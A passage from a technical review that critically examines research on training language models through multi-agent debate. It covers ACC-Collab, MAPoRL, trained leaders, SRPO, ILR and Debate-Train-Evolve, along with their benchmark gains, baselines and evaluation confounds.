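The published error margins make small differences look more certain than they are. Some 95% intervals on BBH are as narrow as ±0.3 points, but with 1,260 test questions, the choice of questions alone would give an interval of nearly ±3 points at these accuracies. The narrow intervals presumably measure score variation between repeated runs on the same questions.

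The tables also lack a baseline score for an untrained actor paired with an untrained critic. The untrained debate is the symmetric kind introduced by Du and colleagues, in which every agent answers. The 3.7 points therefore combine the effect of training with the effect of a different format.

### The actor does most of the work

The middle columns come from the paper's most informative experiment. On BoolQ, Llama-3 scored 81.1% in untrained debate, 86.7% with a trained actor and an untrained critic, and 88.7% with both trained. The trained actor therefore achieved about three quarters of the full gain without a trained critic. The share is higher across all fifteen combinations, where the trained actor with an untrained critic beat untrained debate by an average of 3.1 points, and a trained critic added another half a point.

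The same columns indicate that Gemma-2's loss on MMLU came mostly from the actor, the model that answers the questions. The trained critic, working with an untrained actor, lowered the team's accuracy by 1.2 points, while the trained actor lowered it by 5.9.

The critic also learned something from training. An untrained actor paired with a trained critic beat untrained debate by 2.3 points on average, and for Mistral, training the critic raised accuracy more than training the actor on MMLU, BBH and ARC. The untrained actor's own ability can't have changed, so if the format made no difference, the 2.3-point gain came entirely through the conversation. The gains from training the actor and the critic overlap, though, because a critic that can spot an error has less to add once the actor has learned to avoid it.

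According to Estornell and colleagues, untrained critics were too agreeable and tended to tell the actor that its response was correct, then add a detail. Trained critics disagreed more often and at greater length. In one published example, about a psychology experiment by Aronson and Mills, the actor answered that people who went through a severe initiation rated the group as less interesting. The untrained critic called this correct. The trained critic argued for the right answer, that they rated it as more interesting, and gave two reasons. Training affected the actors' accuracy but had no noticeable effect on their style.

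The critic does worse in other examples. In one, the trained critic endorsed a wrong answer about zygotes and used its comment to refute the alternatives. In another, it agreed with the actor that none of the options was correct, then argued for "the fact that the correct answer is D". A model might write this way if it had learned from comments written with the answer in the prompt. At test time the prompt doesn't include the answer, but the critic still sounds confident whether or not it has any basis for its claims.

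A trained critic that argues for a particular option is in effect a second answerer, so some of the 2.3 points may come from its having learned to solve the questions rather than to find faults in the actor's reasoning. The actor was wrong in all the published examples, so they don't show how often the critic, now readier to disagree, talks the actor out of a right answer. The reward does discourage this, because comments that have this effect get a low r.

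The researchers also asked GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, to judge whether each agent followed correct steps towards the answer during the discussions, because there is no answer key for intermediate steps. By this measure, training improved the accuracy of the steps or left it about the same. This is some evidence that the pair did not reach better answers through worse reasoning, though it relies on one model's opinion of another's reasoning. Where the answers improved but the steps did not, the actor may simply have become better at guessing among the options.

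### The actor's first answer

In ACC-Collab, the actor answers in round 0 before reading any criticism, so its accuracy in that round is its standalone accuracy. Every run therefore produces this figure, and subtracting the untrained model's round 0 score from it would give S₁ − S₀.

Estornell and colleagues plot accuracy round by round for all five datasets, but their tables contain only scores after the fifth round. On BoolQ, they report that their actor was ahead in round 0, before any debate, as well as in round 4. They conclude that "in some cases" their training produces a better actor without debate than SFT or DebateGPT, which trains one model on debate transcripts to answer alone. This claim is about BoolQ, and they make no similar claim in the text for MMLU, BBH, SCIQ or ARC.

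For those four benchmarks, the swapped pairs give indirect evidence. If untrained critics mostly agree with whatever the actor wrote, an actor paired with one should rarely change its answer, and its final score should be fairly close to its first. On that assumption, the trained actors probably got better at answering alone on BBH and SCIQ, where they beat untrained debate by two to seven points with an untrained partner. On ARC they barely gained. The MMLU results are mixed. Mistral's actor gained 3.6 points and Llama-3's gained 1.6, but Gemma-2's almost certainly got worse at answering alone.

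The assumption could fail. Training may have taught the actor to reconsider its answer whenever it gets a comment, even an empty one, and much of the improvement would then come after round 0. Results from Estornell and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Averaged over the datasets, ACC-Collab+ had the largest percentage improvement from round 0 to round 4 for all three models, whereas Mistral barely improved with untrained debate. So training made the discussion itself more productive, and the final scores overstate what the actor can do alone by an amount that varies by dataset.

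### Is it debate, or practice on the test's own kind of question?

Even if the actor's first answers improved on most of the benchmarks, that would not show that debate improved them. The method uses the answer key at every step, to supply the hints, grade the simulated rounds and, through r, determine which response in a pair is preferred. Estornell and colleagues also trained a separate actor-critic pair for each benchmark and tested it on held-out questions from the same benchmark. An actor that has seen thousands of BoolQ questions with feedback on its answers ought to get better at BoolQ. It is unknown how the actor-critic pair would do on an unfamiliar kind of task.

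The SFT baseline is meant to control for this, and ACC-Collab beats it in every combination except Gemma-2 on MMLU. SFT improved on untrained debate by only 1.2 points on average, a third of ACC-Collab's gain. Estornell and colleagues explain the difference by saying that SFT improves a model's single answers but does little for collaboration. That may be part of it, but the trained actors kept most of their gain with an untrained critic, which suggests that collaboration isn't the main cause.

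A more mundane explanation is that SFT makes weaker use of an answer key because it has no rejected responses to learn from. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* used the same combined objective as ACC-Collab on one model, with known answers and no debate, and beat both SFT and plain DPO by a wide margin on GSM8K. SFT even left Llama-3 slightly below untrained debate on BoolQ, despite thousands of in-domain examples. *ACC-Collab* does not include the control that would settle the matter, which is an actor trained with the same objective on pairs of right and wrong answers, without a critic.

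*How to Train a Leader* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2025) came closer a year later. It used ACC-Collab as a baseline on a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared it with a single model trained by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response against the others written for the same question. The paper also introduced a different method, in which one model, the leader, reads solutions from three untrained models and writes its own. Only the leader is trained, also by reinforcement learning against the answer key. The discussions in this table again ran for five rounds.

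| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 73.4 | 73.3 | 66.6 |
| Untrained debate among copies | 75.9 | 79.9 | 72.0 |
| ACC-Collab team | 76.1 | 80.2 | 69.8 |
| GRPO model alone | 74.2 | 79.1 | 71.2 |
| Trained leader alone | 75.7 | 85.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained leader with its team | 78.2 | 88.2 | 76.2 |

ACC-Collab's advantage over untrained debate has almost disappeared. It is within the error margins on MMLU and BBH, and on MATH the trained pair scored 2.2 points lower. The GRPO model, which answered once and had never taken part in a debate, came within two points of the ACC-Collab team on two benchmarks and beat it on the third. These are baseline runs in a paper promoting a competing method, so ACC-Collab may not have been tuned as well as it could be, but two of the researchers had helped to design it and had no obvious reason to run it badly. A model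 with more mathematics and reasoning in its original training may have less to learn from this procedure.

The leader's row is the most useful for anyone who wants a single model, because it shows how the leader scored alone. Without its team, the leader beat the untrained model by 2.3, 12.2 and 6.3 points on the three benchmarks, and it beat the GRPO model on all three. Estornell and colleagues suggest that reading other solutions during training exposes the leader to approaches it would not have found by itself. Adding the team at test time raised accuracy by about three more points.

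This is better evidence than the original paper has that training among other agents can help a model answer alone. It isn't quite evidence about debate, because during the main training stage the leader sees only the others' first answers, before any discussion. The team also included a Llama and a Gemma model, so the leader could learn from models that knew different things. When the researchers trained a leader with three copies of Qwen instead, its score with the team on BBH fell from 88.2% to 81.6%, although its score on MATH was as good as before. They don't report how that leader scored alone, which would show what a model can gain from copies of itself.

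## Multi-agent post-co-training: reinforcement learning for a whole team

ACC-Collab trains its actor and critic one at a time. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train all the agents in a debate at once. They call this post-co-training because the agents learn together after a model's ordinary training. As in ordinary multi-agent debate, the agents all have the same job, and the team's answer is the majority vote over their last answers.

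Training made these teams much better at discussion. But when Park and colleagues gave the trained models the questions without any other answers to read, the models did no better than before training.

### Why train every agent

The case for joint training rests on a small game in which an agent can either collaborate with its partner or act alone. Acting alone earns R_ind. A turn spent on collaboration that hasn't yet paid off earns R_col, which may be less, since another agent's working can mislead. Once both agents have collaborated, each earns R_syn, the payoff from their combined effort. If π is the probability that the partner collaborates, then collaborating is worthwhile when

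(R_syn − R_ind)π ≥ R_ind − R_col

The left side is the expected benefit, and the right side is the reward given up by trying. A two-turn version of the game gives exactly this condition. An agent that collaborates in the first turn earns R_col, then R_syn if the partner also collaborated or R_ind if it didn't. An agent that acts alone in both turns earns 2R_ind.

Suppose the payoffs are chances of a right answer, with R_ind at 0.6, R_col at 0.5 and R_syn at 0.8. Collaborating is then worthwhile only if π is at least 0.5. If the partner collaborates one time in five (π = 0.2), collaborating has an expected payoff of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.14 over the two turns, compared with 1.2 for acting alone. Training one agent while leaving this partner unchanged will therefore teach the agent to ignore it. If the partner collaborates nine times in ten (π = 0.9), the expected payoff of collaborating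 rises to 1.28, which is better than acting alone.

This is a reason to train the partner too, but training both may not be enough. By the same inequality, if both agents start out collaborating less than half the time, each does better by collaborating even less, so joint training could end with two agents that ignore each other.

Training only one agent can also work. *AgentPO* describes a method that trains a "collaborator" agent and keeps the rest of the team fixed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the main problem-solver, the method improved accuracy by 5.6% over a strong baseline, using only 500 training examples. The leader model described in the previous section also learned to use the answers of three untrained models. In terms of the game, fixed partners may already be useful enough to make collaboration worthwhile.

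### Giving an answer credit for what follows

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer in the debate. MAPoRL gets these scores from a verifier, a separate model trained to judge whether a response is correct. Park and colleagues trained one verifier on 7,463 problems from GSM8K and another on 10,000 from ANLI, a test in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a passage. People wrote ANLI's questions to fool strong models.

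The agents therefore learn from the answer key only indirectly, through the verifier, which leaves room for reward hacking. To limit this, Park and colleagues trained the agents on different questions from the verifier, using 12,800 synthetic school mathematics problems and 12,800 questions from ANLI. They also tested the teams against the known answers, so agents that only fooled the verifier would not have scored better.

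An agent's reward depends on its own answer and on the answers that come after it. For an answer given at turn t of a debate with T turns, the reward is the expected value of

R = (v + γm_(t+1) + γ²m_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)m_T) / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−t))

Here v is the verifier's score for the answer itself, and m_k is the average score of all the agents' answers at a later turn k. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant turns count less. Park and colleagues call this an influence-aware reward.

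In a three-turn debate with γ set to 0.5, suppose an agent gives a poor answer at turn 2 that scores 0.2, but its working contains a useful step. If the average score at turn 3 is 0.8, the agent's reward for turn 2 is (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.4. If that average were 0.2, the reward would be 0.2. An agent can therefore get a higher reward for a wrong answer that helps the team than for one that doesn't. At the last turn, the reward is just the verifier's score because there are no later turns to count.

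Other agents might have improved at turn 3 regardless of what this agent wrote. The training algorithm, multi-agent PPO (proximal policy optimisation), partly corrects for this. It trains a value function alongside each agent to predict the reward from the debate so far. Training makes an answer's words more probable if the reward is higher than predicted, and less probable if it is lower. An improvement that was already likely therefore has little effect on the agent's training. PPO also limits how far each update can move the model, and a further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

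GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, so it is harder to use with a team, whose agents no longer see the same prompt after the first turn. *Stronger-MAS* addresses this problem for teams whose agents have different roles. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) have since used a multi-agent variant of GRPO to train teams for writing and coding, in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

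In the general form of MAPoRL, each agent has a separate set of weights and a separate value function for each turn. Liu and colleagues instead train one model on its own disagreements, and one reason they give is the resources needed to train and deploy whole teams.

Park and colleagues also tried adding four bonuses to the reward. Each has a matching penalty of the same size.

| Incentive | Bonus | Penalty |
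|---|---|---|
| α₁ | The agent corrects its answer when the majority was right | The agent abandons a right answer that the majority shared |
| α₀ | The agent corrects its answer although the majority was wrong | The agent abandons a right answer when the majority was wrong |
| β₁ | The agent was right, and the majority then moves from wrong to right | The agent was right, and the majority then moves from right to wrong |
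| β₀ | The agent was wrong, and the majority then moves from wrong to right | The agent was wrong, and the majority then moves from right to wrong |

The α incentives concern how an agent revises its answer, and the β incentives concern its effect on the other agents. β₀ is the strangest of the four because it rewards a wrong answer that comes before a correction. A mistake can contain a useful idea, but the agent gets the same bonus if the others ignored the mistake.

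### What the trained teams could do

Park and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Phi-3-mini, which has 3.4 billion parameters, and also used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B. To save memory, they mostly compressed the models and trained small adapters, and they limited answers to 300 tokens on GSM8K and 250 on ANLI. In the main experiment, they trained with two agents and tested with three, using three turns in both cases.

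The table gives the team's accuracy after each turn, in per cent. For the teams trained and tested on the same task, each figure is the published share of answers that stayed right plus the published share that became right.

| Test and training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K, trained on school mathematics | 67.7 | 79.7 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K, trained on ANLI | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
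| ANLI, untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| ANLI, trained on ANLI | 48.1 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| ANLI, trained on school mathematics | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

Discussion among untrained agents barely changed accuracy at turn 2 and lowered it at turn 3, even though Park and colleagues allowed these agents twice as many tokens per answer. The trained teams improved at every turn. On GSM8K, the team trained on mathematics finished almost 17 points ahead of the untrained one, a gap far larger than the standard error of about 1.3 points on each score.

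On GSM8K, about three fifths of the trained team's advantage at turn 2 came from keeping right answers. The share of answers that went from right to wrong at that turn was 9.1% without training and 2.3% with it. The share that went from wrong to right rose by less, from 10.2% to 14.3%.

The pattern was different on ANLI. Corrections at turn 2 rose from 7.6% to 12.7%, but the trained agents also abandoned right answers slightly more often, up from 7.2% to 8.6% of the time. Training seems to have made them more likely to change their answers, and on balance this helped.

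The added incentives had little effect. The clearest result came from a two-turn experiment with α₁, in which agents abandoned a right answer that the majority shared in 2.7% of cases with the incentive and 5.3% without it. The incentive didn't make them more likely to accept a correction from the majority.

For α₀, Park and colleagues report a relative improvement of 2.6% in how agents revise when the majority is wrong. But the baseline they used doesn't match the shares in the same table, and recalculating it from those shares leaves no improvement. They also report a relative improvement of 17.2% from β₀, which is about a quarter of a percentage point. They describe the gain in three-turn debates with all four incentives switched on as relatively modest, and most of the benefit came from the basic reward.

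### How much carries over to a different task

A team trained only on ANLI scored 72.0% on GSM8K at turn 3, compared with 64.0% for an untrained team. Training on mathematics raised the turn-3 ANLI score from 46.8% to 50.7%. Park and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned a general ability to collaborate. ANLI contains little that would teach a model arithmetic, so the GSM8K gain is good evidence that training changed how the agents handle one another's answers.

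The eight-point difference on GSM8K makes the transfer look larger than it was, because the untrained team lost almost five points between turns 2 and 3. A user could have stopped that team after its first vote, when its accuracy was 67.7%. The trained team's discussion added 4.3 points to that vote. On ANLI, the equivalent gain after training on mathematics was 2.5 points.

The gains from discussion were also larger when the training and test tasks matched, at 13.2 points on GSM8K and 5.1 on ANLI. Training on ANLI produced about a third of the GSM8K gain, and training on mathematics produced about half of the ANLI gain. The rest of each gain may depend on habits that only help with one kind of question, such as checking another agent's arithmetic.

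Imitating good debates did not work as well. Park and colleagues generated 12,800 debates with untrained agents, kept those where the final vote was right, and chose the 1,280 whose final answers the verifier scored highest. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered GSM8K accuracy to 57.8% at turn 2 and 52.5% at turn 3, both about 11 points below the untrained team. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is, didn't remove the decline.

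Park and colleagues suggest that SFT needs much more data, or isn't suited to teaching collaboration. The choice of transcripts may also have contributed to the failure. Many debates that end with the right answer probably had it from the start, so they contain few examples of an agent rejecting a bad argument. Multiagent finetuning addresses this by giving corrections extra weight, and its teams did improve through SFT. The failure is therefore evidence against choosing transcripts by their final answer more than against imitation in general.

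In their last experiments, Park and colleagues trained pairs of different models over two turns, Phi-3 with Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3 with Llama-3-8B. They report that such pairs can do better together than either model alone.

### The trained models without a team

The agents could simply have learned more mathematics from the 12,800 practice problems. To check, Park and colleagues gave the models trained for turns 2 and 3 the original question without any debate to read. This directly tests the models' standalone accuracy.

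| Shown only the question | Untrained Phi-3 | Model trained for turn 2 | Model trained for turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.9 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| ANLI | 45.1 | 45.8 | 45.3 |

No score changed by more than 0.7 points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the true change could be a point or two in either direction, which is still much smaller than the team's gain on GSM8K. Park and colleagues conclude that training improved collaboration rather than knowledge of the task.

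That conclusion holds for these models, but the experiment gave them little chance to get better at answering alone. Park and colleagues trained the models only on turns 2 and 3. They left out turn 1 because they regard the first answer as mainly a matter of knowledge, and because they wanted both teams to start from the same point. Every training prompt therefore contained earlier answers, and the models were never rewarded for answering a question on its own. An agent that can read several answers may get most of its reward by choosing well among them, a skill that doesn't help a model answering alone.

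The unfamiliar prompt could also have hidden some learning, because a model that has only practised revising may not apply what it knows in the same way when it writes a first answer. So the result shows that a team can become much more accurate while its members' standalone accuracy doesn't change, but not that this would still happen if reinforcement learning also covered the first turn.

On GSM8K, one copy scored about 61% alone, the vote at turn 1 scored 67.7%, and the team trained on ANLI scored 72.0% after discussion. The final team beat the untrained single model by 11.1 points. If we take the trained model's standalone accuracy as 61.1%, then 0.2 points of that gain came from the model getting better at answering alone, 6.6 from voting and 4.3 from discussion.

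This split is only approximate because the solo scores and the vote come from different tests, and Park and colleagues don't give a solo GSM8K score for the team trained on ANLI. The vote also comes from untrained agents, since training skipped turn 1. For the team trained on mathematics, the same calculation gives 0.2 points for the model alone, 6.6 for voting and 13.2 for discussion.

The comparison between voting and discussion doesn't use equal budgets either. The team writes nine answers, and a vote over nine independent answers might have closed part of the 4.3-point gap, though it seems less likely to have closed the 13.2-point gap.

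### Training against an unreliable partner

Agents that train together may come to depend on each other's habits. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, focus especially on free-riding, where one agent leaves the work to its partner. In one example, both agents earn 1 if at least one of them does the work. An agent that works has 0.4 deducted, so it earns 0.6, but if its partner always works, it can earn 1 by doing nothing. Working is the better choice only if the chance that the partner does nothing is above 40%.

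SRPO (strategically risk-averse policy optimisation) trains each agent to prepare for that possibility. During training, an adversary takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's reward. The adversary is also penalised for behaving differently from the real partner, so the agent faces plausible failures rather than arbitrary sabotage. The baseline is independent PPO, in which each agent learns with its ordinary partner.

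Most of the experiments use small simulated games, but one uses debate. In it, two agents using Qwen models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters answer GSM8K questions over three rounds. Qu and colleagues then paired agents that had not trained together and counted a question as correct only if both agents answered correctly. SRPO beat independent PPO in all six pairings. The largest improvement, reported as 19.27%, is a relative figure for a rise in joint accuracy from 71.1% to 84.8%, or 13.7 percentage points. The other five gains were between 1.7 and 4.3 points.

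They also paired each trained agent with an untrained Llama model of 1 billion parameters and measured the trained agent's own accuracy. The gains ranged from 1.6 to 8.4 points, and the largest relative gain was 14.49%, from 55.2% to 63.2%. These results support the claim that SRPO makes an agent harder to mislead. Neither comparison includes an untrained Qwen model, so the figures can't show how much training improved that model.

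The results also show that an agent's accuracy in a debate can reveal little about its own ability. The smallest Qwen model reached a joint accuracy of 87.3% with the 4-billion-parameter model as its partner, so it must have been right at least that often. With the untrained Llama, it was right 40.5% of the time. It probably reached the higher score by adopting the stronger model's answers.

In an appendix, Qu and colleagues compare accuracy before and after debate while the agents train. They use the first answer to measure individual reasoning and the last to measure coordination, and report that SRPO changes only coordination. This partly agrees with Park and colleagues, since SRPO's advantage lies in how agents use each other's answers. But the appendix compares SRPO with independent PPO, not with the untrained model, so it isn't further evidence that standalone accuracy stays flat. If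 both methods had raised first-answer accuracy by ten points, the comparison would still show no difference.

In the agents' own training setup, accuracy after debate was slightly lower with SRPO than with independent PPO. Qu and colleagues expected this, because SRPO agents train with a partner that is trying to mislead them. SRPO's benefit appears when the agents are paired with a different partner.

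### When joint training does help a model alone

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Learning for LLM Reasoning*, reached a different result with MAPoRL, which they ran as a baseline for their own method. They trained pairs of different models on 11,000 competition problems from MATH, then tested each model separately. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Each model has two MAPoRL scores because it trained with two different partners.

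| Model, answering alone | Untrained | PPO without a partner | GRPO without a partner | MAPoRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0 | 37.6 | 37.7 | 39.9 and 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 53.3 and 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.7 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 57.5 and 57.6 |

Every model improved, by between 2.2 and 5.9 points. Ordinary PPO on the same questions, without any partner, produced roughly three fifths of that improvement, so joint training might explain the remaining one or two points. Lin and colleagues don't specify which turns they trained in their version of MAPoRL. If they trained first answers, that would explain why their models improved when answering alone and those of Park and colleagues did not.

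Llama gained the most, and it always trained with a stronger Qwen model, so it may have picked up better methods from its partner. But the largest Qwen model also did better with MAPoRL than with ordinary PPO, even though both of its partners were weaker. Lin and colleagues also adapted multiagent finetuning so that each model answers alone, and this version scored within half a point of ordinary SFT.

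Their own method, ILR (interactive learning for LLM reasoning), is designed to improve the answers a model gives alone. Two models solve a problem, comment on each other's solutions and write new ones. The models are prompted to cooperate on hard problems and compete on easier ones. If a model's first solution was right and its revision is wrong, training uses the first solution. Otherwise it uses the revision.

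ILR then removes the discussion from the training example, so the model learns to produce the chosen solution from the question alone, which is all it is given at test time. MAPoRL's later turns instead reward answers to prompts that include other agents' work. ILR also adjusts each model's reward based on how well its partner's solutions scored. Llama reached 40.9% with ILR, about a point higher than with MAPoRL.

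Lin and colleagues also tried ILR with two copies of the same Llama model, using different prompts to vary their solutions. This is close to the test missing from the work on trained leaders, because it measures how much a model improves at answering alone after training with copies of itself. In a single run, the copies scored 39.7% and 40.1%, compared with 38.6% for GRPO with twice its usual number of samples and up to 41.5% for ILR with two different models.

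The copies' advantage over GRPO is 1.1 to 1.6 points, which is too small to be sure of from one run. Sixty of the test questions make up a fifth of the average, so each of them can move the average by a third of a point. Different partners appear to help more than copies do.

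## Using debate transcripts to teach one model to answer alone

ILR removes the discussion from its training examples, so each model practises answering from the question alone. Other groups have built whole methods on this step. They run debates only to produce training material for one model, which then answers without the team.

The main reason to train a model on debate transcripts is to save computation. If a model can learn to give a debate's corrected answers directly, the debates are needed only for training, and users can get an answer without running a new one. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" that takes more computation to run. Here the teacher is a team of debating models, which may be copies of the student.

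The trainer runs debates on a set of questions, selects some of the answers or reasoning, trains one model to produce the selected material from the question alone, and tests that model on new questions without a debate. In the train-timetable example, if B and C change their answers to 95 minutes, the trainer might pair the question with A's working and leave out the disagreement.

The test score is then S₁, the trained model's standalone accuracy, and subtracting S₀ gives a gain that excludes any effect of voting or discussion at test time. These methods are therefore the most direct test so far of whether training on debates helps a model answer alone. However, the gain could instead come from an answer key used to select the training material, or from a teacher that was better than the student to begin with.

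### DebateGPT and the simplest version

DebateGPT (2024), a baseline for ACC-Collab, was an early system of this kind. *ACC-Debate* (2024), an early version of *ACC-Collab*, describes DebateGPT as using debate to improve the fine-tuning data for a single model that gives single responses.

The single-agent variant that Subramaniam and colleagues tried is the simplest form of this method, with no answer key and no stronger teacher. Changes in its standalone accuracy ranged from −0.6 to +15.6 points. The closest control was trained on answers that had won a plain vote, but its test answers were also chosen by vote, so its score can't be compared with these standalone results.

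Subramaniam and colleagues also noticed that the responses a debate settles on tend to be similar in style and method, so a student trained to imitate them gets mostly examples of one way to solve each problem. The two later methods try to teach the student more from the debates, one by changing how it trains and the other by changing its training data.

### Debate, Train, Evolve: agreement as a reward

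In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) first tried the original debate prompt on small open-weight models and found that it helped very little. Agents often dropped a correct answer and copied another agent's confident wrong one, which happened in 28% of debates among three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Agents also tended to favor longer explanations.

The replacement prompt, reflect-critique-refine, is meant to make copying harder. Each agent must say why its own answer could be wrong, point out a flaw in each of two other agents' solutions, and change its answer only if it can add a new step of reasoning. In the published wording, which is looser, agents are asked to look for errors and then defend, correct or adopt an answer, with no rule about new steps. Averaged over eight models, the new prompt raised the debating team's accuracy by 1.9 points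 on GSM8K and 3.7 on GSM-Plus, which contains altered and mostly harder versions of GSM8K questions. The rate of unreasoned copying on GSM-Plus fell from 0.28 to 0.13.

A debate stops as soon as all the agents agree, which can be before anyone has read anyone else's answer. Otherwise it runs for up to five rounds and ends in a vote. The resulting answer, y*, becomes the pseudo-label. The student then answers the question alone and earns

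r = 2 × [its answer is y*] + 0.5 × [its format is right] + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not, and length is in tokens. A well-formatted answer of 120 tokens earns 2.68 if it matches the debate's answer and 0.68 if it doesn't.

The training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each answer against the others written for the same question, as in the earlier example with groups of eight solutions. The group's average score replaces the value function in PPO, so there is no second model to train.

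Nothing in the reward comes from the debate except its final answer. Srivastava and colleagues do extract a shortened explanation from each debate, keeping steps that at least two agents gave or that introduce new algebra, but the formula doesn't use it. The student therefore learns which answer the team settled on, not how the team got there. Three copies that voted without talking would have supplied a label of the same form, and on every question where the first answers agreed, it would have been the same label. (*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* instead uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at using the debate itself.)

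The length bonus may also have too much influence on easy questions. On these, the answers in a group may all match y* and have the right format, so their rewards differ only by length. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is then tiny, so a slightly shorter answer is reinforced as strongly as a correct answer would be on a hard question. Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.4 points on GSM8K after training, which Srivastava and colleagues attribute to shortcuts that hurt it on easier questions, and the length bonus could be one source of those shortcuts.

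After training, the student replaces its earlier version in the debating team, and the cycle can repeat with better debaters. The procedure runs for up to five cycles, stopping early if the reward improves by less than 1%. The first cycle gave nearly all of the benefit.

### How much of the team's advantage one model kept

The main result is an average gain of 8.92 percentage points in accuracy on GSM-Plus across six models, each answering alone. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy, for example, rose from 42.0% to 55.9%, a gain of 13.9 points, or 33% in relative terms.

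| GSM-Plus | Untrained, alone | Three copies, no exchange | Three copies, debating | Trained, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.3 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6 | 73.6 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.8 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6 | 61.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |

(The debating scores come from the detailed three-agent results. For four of the models, the score that Srivastava and colleagues give for a three-agent team in their main comparison matches one of their two-agent runs.)

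Before training, the smallest model scored 42.0% alone, and a team of three copies debating scored 53.3%, an advantage of 11.3 points. After training on the team's answers, the model scored 55.9% answering once on its own, which was higher than the team's score. Its gain of 13.9 points was 123% of the team's advantage (13.9 / 11.3).

A share above 100% is possible. The student is trained on the team's answers to thousands of questions, and the errors in those answers may partly cancel out while the correct answers reinforce one another. Training also rewards the right format, which a debate doesn't do, and a small model may lose marks for answers that the grading program can't read. But a share this high is also a reason to check what the 42.0% measures.

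The "no exchange" column suggests a problem with the comparison. In those runs the agents used a temperature of zero, so each model always chose its most probable next word. Identical copies then give identical answers, so there is almost never anything to discuss, and not one agent in the smallest model's team changed between right and wrong. The team's score should therefore be close to the single model's, but it is about five points higher for all six models. Since discussion can't have caused this, the solo and debate runs must have differed in how Srivastava and colleagues prompted, sampled or graded them.

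If the no-exchange score is the fairer baseline, the average gain from training falls from 8.9 points to 3.7. The smallest model still gains 8.6, but Qwen2.5-7B gains only 1.1, about the size of the standard error on a test of 2,400 questions. The team's advantage shrinks even more, and for the two Llama models it disappears.

This may not be the fairer baseline, because the trained models could have been graded like the untrained single models. However, results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, suggest that they weren't. After training on GSM8K, the six models scored an average of 1.7 points higher on ARC-Easy than they had originally, but their final scores were on average within 0.2 points of what two untrained copies got with no exchange. The simplest explanation is that the trained models shared whatever advantage the debate runs had.

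Another weakness of GSM-Plus as a test is that the students had probably trained on the test questions, though with the team's answers instead of the official ones. GSM-Plus consists of eight altered versions of each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, or 10,552 in total. Srivastava and colleagues trained the students on a pool of exactly that size and tested them on 2,400 GSM-Plus questions.

GSM8K gives a cleaner estimate, because it has separate training questions and the two baselines are nearly equal. The average gain there was 3.1 points over the original score and 2.6 over the no-exchange score. Most of the gain came from two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

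Even these figures are probably somewhat too high. Srivastava and colleagues trained each model with six combinations of training length and temperature, and they usually report the best of the six test scores. Choosing a setting this way requires an answer key, which the method is supposed not to need. On GSM-Plus, using the same setting for all six models would have given an average gain of 2.0 to 7.2 points over the original baseline, depending on the setting. For the largest Qwen model, the reported 78.9% is three points higher than any of its six detailed results.

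### What the student learned from

Srivastava and colleagues describe their method as using the debaters' agreement instead of ground-truth answers. But their description of the training code lists a reward for "answer correctness", and it isn't clear whether a correct answer is one that matches the debaters' agreed answer or one that matches an answer key. In the main experiments, the debaters were copies of the student model, so it did not learn from a stronger teacher.

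They didn't train a control on the same number of samples without debate. Two of their other comparisons bear on the question, though. In one, they used the debate data in three different ways and tested the resulting models alone on GSM-Plus:

| Model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8 | 58.3 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 74.7 |

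Of the three methods, only SFT simply imitates the debate's answers, and it did worst. It lowered accuracy for two of the three models, and for the smallest it only matched the no-exchange score. Srivastava and colleagues attribute GRPO's better results to scoring each solution against others in its group and to a tighter limit on how far the model drifts. GRPO also trains the student on its own solutions, scored by whether they reach the agreed answer, which is an advantage that doesn't depend on debate.

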